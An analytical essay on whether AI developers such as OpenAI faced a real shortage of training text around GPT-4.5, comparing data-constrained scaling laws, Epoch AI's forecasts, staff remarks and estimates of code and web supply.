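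Lovelace and colleagues found the reverse. In one of their tests, with 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10^19 FLOP, their law gave an optimum of 5 billion parameters and two epochs at standard weight decay, and 2.5 billion parameters and four epochs at strong weight decay. These are 0.2 and 0.8 training tokens per parameter. The second model did better, with a perplexity of 16.6 against 18.2, so the best ratio also depends on the training settings. However, the shortage in that test was severe: by the rule of thumb, it needed 20 times as much text as it had, whereas a dense run at 10^26 FLOP would need only 2.5 times the low supply.

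More recent work casts doubt on both recommendations. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) followed the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues on 100 million unique tokens. The predicted loss fell to 3.35 at 10^19 FLOP and then rose as the budget grew, so the recipe can't be making the best use of the extra compute. They blame keeping settings such as weight decay fixed as models grow.

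Baron and colleagues fitted rules for adjusting those settings to dataset size, model size and the number of epochs. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling). The loss fell to 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and below 3.20 at 10^20. Their largest dataset had 400 million tokens, so it is very uncertain whether ensembling would work as well at 10^26 FLOP. If it did, a developer short of text would do best to split the budget among several models, and a single ratio of tokens to parameters would no longer describe the run.

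Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, adds the cost of data to the calculation and finds that as text gets more expensive, it becomes better to train on a smaller dataset for more epochs. A developer that had to license or scan its text might therefore have repeated it well before the supply ran out.

For two to four passes, these effects are probably smaller than the uncertainty about r. Entries near a boundary, such as the 2% shortfall at r = 45, could fall on either side of it.

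### Epoch AI's forecast for 2028

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that language models would use the whole stock of public human text around 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. In their forecast, the training run that would use the whole stock takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 500 times 10^26 FLOP. Fortune (2024) nevertheless presented the forecast shortage as a bottleneck that could hurt OpenAI in the near future.

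The forecast gives equal weight to two projections of how much text developers will use. One continues the historical growth in dataset sizes, about 2.4-fold a year, from around 10 trillion tokens. The other calculates the number of tokens, D, from projected training compute, C, using the rule of thumb for dense models, D = √(20C/6). The average of the two projections reaches the stock of text at about 400 trillion effective tokens. By the same rule, training on that many tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^14)²/20 = 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

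The high supply gives nearly the same answer with four generous passes, 5.3 × 10^28 FLOP, because it starts from the same estimate of the web. Changing one assumption at a time shows what keeps the forecast so far above the runs of 2024 and 2025:

| Assumption | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 113 trillion unique tokens, four passes worth 3.7, r = 20 | 5.3 × 10^28 |
| Supply of 35 trillion instead | 5.1 × 10^27 |
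| Four passes worth 2 as well | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Sparse model with r = 120 as well | 2.5 × 10^26 |

The first change drops the assumptions that one developer can collect the entire indexed web and that 20% of it is usable. The second drops the assumption that large models gain nearly as much from repeated text as small ones did, and the third drops the assumption that the model is dense. Each replacement is reasonable, but together they lower the limit about 200-fold, into the range of GPT-4.5, so the gap between 5 × 10^28 and 10^26 FLOP is a much smaller safety margin than it looks.

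Overtraining also lowers the limit. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that if developers overtrain fivefold, they will use up the stock a year earlier, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 316 trillion tokens at 100 tokens per parameter. Their summary of the work adds that with hundredfold overtraining, the stock would run out in 2025. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion effective tokens support only 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run the size of GPT-4.5 could have used up the public web. But developers overtrain only small models that heavily. Meta overtrained Llama 3 8B nearly 100-fold and Llama 3 70B only about 10-fold.

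Epoch AI reached a similar limit with a simpler calculation in August 2024. The indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times the largest known training set, so a developer could train a model with 30 times the parameters on 30 times the text. That would take 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. The calculation counts every indexed page once, without removing low-quality text or allowing for text to be reused, and these two omissions roughly cancel. The limit falls to 3 × 10^27 FLOP if only 100 trillion tokens are available, which is Epoch AI's low figure for collections such as Common Crawl.

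If training compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's roughly 10^27 FLOP, a 5 × 10^28 FLOP run would come in early 2029, about a year later than the central forecast of 2028 and well inside the forecast's interval. This comparison tests the forecast of compute growth but is little help in judging the estimate of the text stock, on which Epoch AI's record is mixed. Its 2022 forecast estimated the stock of high-quality text at 10 trillion tokens and expected it to run out in 2024. Compute-optimal training of a dense model on one pass over that much text takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about GPT-4's training compute, so the forecast put the limit almost exactly at the scale the largest models had already reached.

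### The shortfall forecast for GPT-5

In April 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported an estimate that GPT-5 would need 60 to 100 trillion tokens if growth continued as before, and that all the high-quality data available might leave it 10 to 20 trillion short. The rule of thumb turns that need into compute:

- 60 trillion tokens: 6 × (6 × 10^13)²/20 = 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP
- 100 trillion tokens: 6 × (10^14)²/20 = 3 × 10^27 FLOP

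These are 10 to 30 times larger than a 10^26 FLOP run. The lower figure matches the trend at the time, since Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have taken 10^27 FLOP of pretraining if it had grown as much as earlier versions did. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its release did not test the forecast.

The shortfall also assumes that each token is used only once. If four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 times as much new text, the need falls to between 16 and 27 trillion unique tokens, less than the middle estimate of supply. Even without repetition, the shortfall would have had little effect. A need of 60 to 100 trillion tokens with a gap of 10 to 20 trillion implies a stock of at least 40 trillion. In the worst case, where a run needs 60 trillion tokens and only 40 trillion exist, training a larger model in one pass would waste about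 6% of the compute.

A sparse model, however, would need 60 to 100 trillion tokens at a much smaller budget. At r = 120, that much text corresponds to 1.8 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the range estimated for GPT-4.5 from the evidence on chips. OpenAI may therefore have needed that much text one model earlier than in the forecast.

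## Why did developers say data was scarce?

According to the comparison of demand and supply, a developer with a large private crawl had enough text for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Yet people at OpenAI said publicly that the company had run into a shortage of data with GPT-4.5. Both can be true, because a run is short of data as soon as compute-optimal training would use more text than the developer has, but a small shortage wastes only a few percent of the compute. GPT-4.5 could well have been in that position if it was a sparse model.

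### What OpenAI's staff said

In April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-4.5 in a recorded conversation with the system architect Amin Tootoonchian, the researcher Daniel Selsam, and Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of the model's pretraining. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the recording, quotes the line that the trade press picked up: "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce." According to a longer remark quoted in notes by Lockwood, OpenAI had mostly been short of compute through GPT-4, but starting with GPT-4.5 it was "much more data bound", at least "for some aspects of the data".

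Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* attributes the line about compute to Altman and links it to OpenAI's freedom to use cloud providers other than Microsoft. That link is probably a misreading. When GPT-4.5 came out in February, Altman had said that OpenAI lacked computing capacity, according to Fortune (2025). In the recording, the line comes from a discussion of how far ordinary pretraining could go. Altman seems to have meant that more compute alone would no longer produce a much better model, which could be true even if OpenAI had no spare chips.

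None of the published quotations includes a token count. OpenAI was more positive about data when it launched GPT-4.5. *Introducing GPT-4.5* credits the model to scaling up both compute and data, so OpenAI had either found more text than it used for GPT-4 or repeated its text more. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, told Kantrowitz that the model matched what the company would predict for half a GPT generation, about ten times the compute plus better methods. A severe shortage of text should have made it miss that prediction. But Chen was promoting a new product, and a mild shortage would have been hard to notice, since training on even half the optimal amount of text wastes only about 16% of the compute.

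### Sutskever's "peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, said at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end because compute was growing and data was not. He said "we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters).

Sources differ on what Sutskever said next. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as saying that "now we've run out" of data. The transcript in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* doesn't contain those words. In it, he says that the field has reached "peak data" and will get no more, but that the existing data will still "let us go quite far". The transcript is probably the better record, because it keeps the hesitations and repetitions of speech,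 while Computing's quotation looks tidied up.

Peak data in this sense means that the stock of text has stopped growing, which can happen long before anyone uses it up. If compute grows fivefold a year and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, the need for text grows about 2.2-fold a year, while the indexed web grows by 10% at most. At that rate, a dense run's requirement would grow from 18 trillion tokens to more than a stock of 35 trillion in about ten months, if each token were used once. Sutskever's argument would therefore hold even if text was plentiful at 10^26 FLOP. Sutskever had left OpenAI by the time of the talk, which did not mention GPT-4.5.

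### Anonymous reports about Orion

The claims about GPT-4.5 come mostly from unnamed staff. In a November 2024 story about Orion, the internal name for GPT-4.5, Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI's models were improving more slowly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Orion model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI researchers gave a lack of high-quality training data as one reason. Digital Trends calls it a major factor. Both outlets were summarising The Information's story, so they count as one piece of evidence.

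In a story that TechCentral carried the same month, Bloomberg's own sources said that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training Orion in September 2024 and that the model did poorly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on. Two people blamed this partly on too little coding data.

OpenAI wasn't the only developer to be disappointed. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest of the reports from that autumn, says that Google's next Gemini model had also improved less than expected, despite more data and processing power. Google has its own web index, book scans and YouTube, so an overall shortage of text can hardly be the whole explanation.

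Another, more mundane explanation is that OpenAI released many improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so the last step to GPT-4.5 looked small, as tmychow points out in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*.

### Was good text short?

The training sets of Llama 3.1 405B and JoyAI-LLM Flash show that large enough collections of text existed. But a developer with 18 trillion tokens can still have too few of the kind it wants.

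Nvidia's Nemotron-CC team gave its top quality label to only an eighth of its unique English tokens. If the same share holds for the middle estimate of web supply, 30 trillion tokens, about 3.8 trillion are that good. If all 5 trillion tokens of code, books, papers and transcripts also count as good text, the total is 8.8 trillion. Four passes over that text would be worth 18 to 33 trillion fresh tokens. That would be just about enough for a dense run at 10^26 FLOP, which needs 18.3 trillion, but not for a sparse run that needs 45 trillion.

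A looser quality standard changes the answer a lot. About 70% of Nvidia's tokens were of medium quality or better, which would leave 26 trillion unique tokens from all sources. That is plenty for the dense run, and the sparse run would waste about 10% of its compute if it used them only once. Whether good text was scarce at this scale therefore depends on how selective OpenAI was. If second-hand reports are right, it trained GPT-4 on about 6.5 trillion unique tokens twice, although Common Crawl held far more raw text. OpenAI may already have preferred repeating selected text to adding more pages, or it may not have collected and cleaned the rest.

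Code is the most plausible case of a real shortage. At the 17% share that Meta used for Llama 3, a dense run of 18.3 trillion tokens would include 3.1 trillion tokens of code, and a sparse run of 45 trillion would include 7.6 trillion. With lenient filtering, GitHub could have supplied about 3.8 trillion in the summer of 2024, but The Stack v2, the best open collection at the time, had only 0.78 trillion. Repeating code in training also seems to work less well than repeating web text. If GPT-4.5 was sparse, OpenAI could easily have run short of code while having enough text overall.

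Josh You believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If so, a lack of public code doesn't explain the difference, because both companies could download the same projects from GitHub. Anthropic may have chosen its code better or done more training on programming tasks after pretraining. Bloomberg's sources did not specify whether Orion lacked code for pretraining or worked examples for later training. If they meant worked examples, the shortage doesn't affect how many unique tokens a 10^26 FLOP run needs.

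(Some of the later training did use machine-made data. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes alignment techniques that train large models on data derived from smaller ones. That is no evidence that OpenAI had run out of human text for pretraining.)

### Did the design need more text?

A sparse design could turn a comfortable supply into a slight shortage. Suppose a developer has 35 trillion unique tokens, the middle supply, and reads them at most once. Using the exponents from Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data, the need for text and the resulting waste are:

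| Training compute (FLOP) | Dense optimum, r = 20 (trillion tokens) | Compute wasted | Sparse optimum, r = 120 (trillion tokens) | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 8.4 | None | 20 | None |
| 10^26 | 18.3 | None | 45 | 2% |
| 10^27 | 58 | 9% | 141 | 49% |

For the sparse model, text first becomes limiting at 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's compute and below the chip-based estimates for GPT-4.5. A developer in this position would be short of compute through GPT-4 and short of data from GPT-4.5 on, which is the sequence the OpenAI team described. The match is partly luck, since the true supply could be several times larger or smaller and nobody has checked the exponents on sparse models. But it shows that the team could accurately have called GPT-4.5 data-bound when the shortage was wasting almost no compute. If the run was nearer 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the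 top of the chip-based range, the optimum would be 100 trillion tokens and the waste about 32%.

GPT-4's reported figures give a smaller number. It reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens using 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 48 tokens per active parameter. At the same ratio, a 10^26 FLOP run would train on 28 trillion tokens, or two passes over 14 trillion unique tokens. OpenAI would have had to roughly double its unique text, which is possible under the middle supply estimate.

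Overtraining is a less likely reason for the remarks. It could have raised the number of tokens a dense run needed to 41 trillion, but GPT-4.5's high price suggests that OpenAI did little of it. Paino also said, according to Windows Central, that OpenAI used much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research to train GPT-4o. If GPT-4o was as heavily overtrained as Nesov suspects, it would have needed even more text than GPT-4.5, and the team would probably have mentioned a shortage there first.

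### The next tenfold increase

Parts of the recording are clearly about future models. When the conversation turned to the next tenfold jump, one answer was fault tolerance, the ability to keep a run going when hardware fails. According to Deciphr AI, a speaker said in the same part of the discussion that the transformer, the design underlying GPT models, uses data very well, but that there is "a ceiling to how deep of an insight it can gain".

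If the team was thinking of 10^27 FLOP, it could have worried about data even if there was enough at 10^26. The sparse run that wasted 2% of its compute at 10^26 FLOP would waste about half at 10^27. Repeating the text would help, but four passes over 35 trillion tokens are worth 70 to 130 trillion tokens of new text, less than the 141 trillion the sparse run would need. A dense run would need only 58 trillion.

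A full GPT generation means a hundred times the compute, which would raise the optimum for a dense model from 18.3 to 183 trillion tokens, more than the high estimate of supply, 113 trillion. So a company that planned in GPT generations had good reason to worry about text well before it ran out. The remark about being data-bound from GPT-4.5 on fits this explanation less well, because it refers to a model OpenAI had already trained.

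### Learning more from each token

The OpenAI team also discussed data efficiency, or getting the same result from less text. One participant expected to be "stacking data efficiency wins", 10% here and 20% there, much as researchers had spent decades finding ways to save compute. A tenfold increase in compute calls for 3.2 times as much text. About twelve successive gains of 10%, or a little over six of 20%, would have the same effect as that increase in text.

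The same speaker thought it would be foolish to predict that progress would hit a wall, which suggests that the company had not used up its text.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports the team's estimate that language models are about 100,000 times less data-efficient than people. A learner that much more efficient would need 183 million tokens, or about 150 million words, instead of the 18.3 trillion tokens that a dense 10^26 FLOP run needs. The gap would be just as large if OpenAI had ten times as much text, so it isn't evidence of a shortage. In the NeurIPS talk, Sutskever similarly said that people still learn better than algorithms that need about as many data points as they have parameters.

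### Post-training, deadlines and chips

Training compute can stall even when text is not scarce. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to better returns from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. It says new reasoning methods had cut the pretraining needed for a given performance about tenfold. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reports that Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made the same point about GPT-4.5, saying that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025. The article also lists dwindling good data among the problems of pretraining.

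OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. Suitable post-training data also takes time to collect. Epoch AI says the possible limits on later runs include shortages of good pretraining text and of the practice tasks that models need for post-training.

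Chip supply better explains why there was no 10^27 FLOP run than it explains any trouble at 10^26. The larger run would probably have tied up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which Josh You told Transformer "would be pretty irresponsible". A run of GPT-4.5's size was far more affordable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, so even if GPT-4.5 cost $500 million, that would have been a tenth of the total.

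Josh You expected no pretraining run to reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027. GPT-6 Astra's total training compute came close to that figure in 2026, after OpenAI had added many more chips. This is consistent with chips having been the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence about whether enough text existed, because pretraining may account for only part of that compute.
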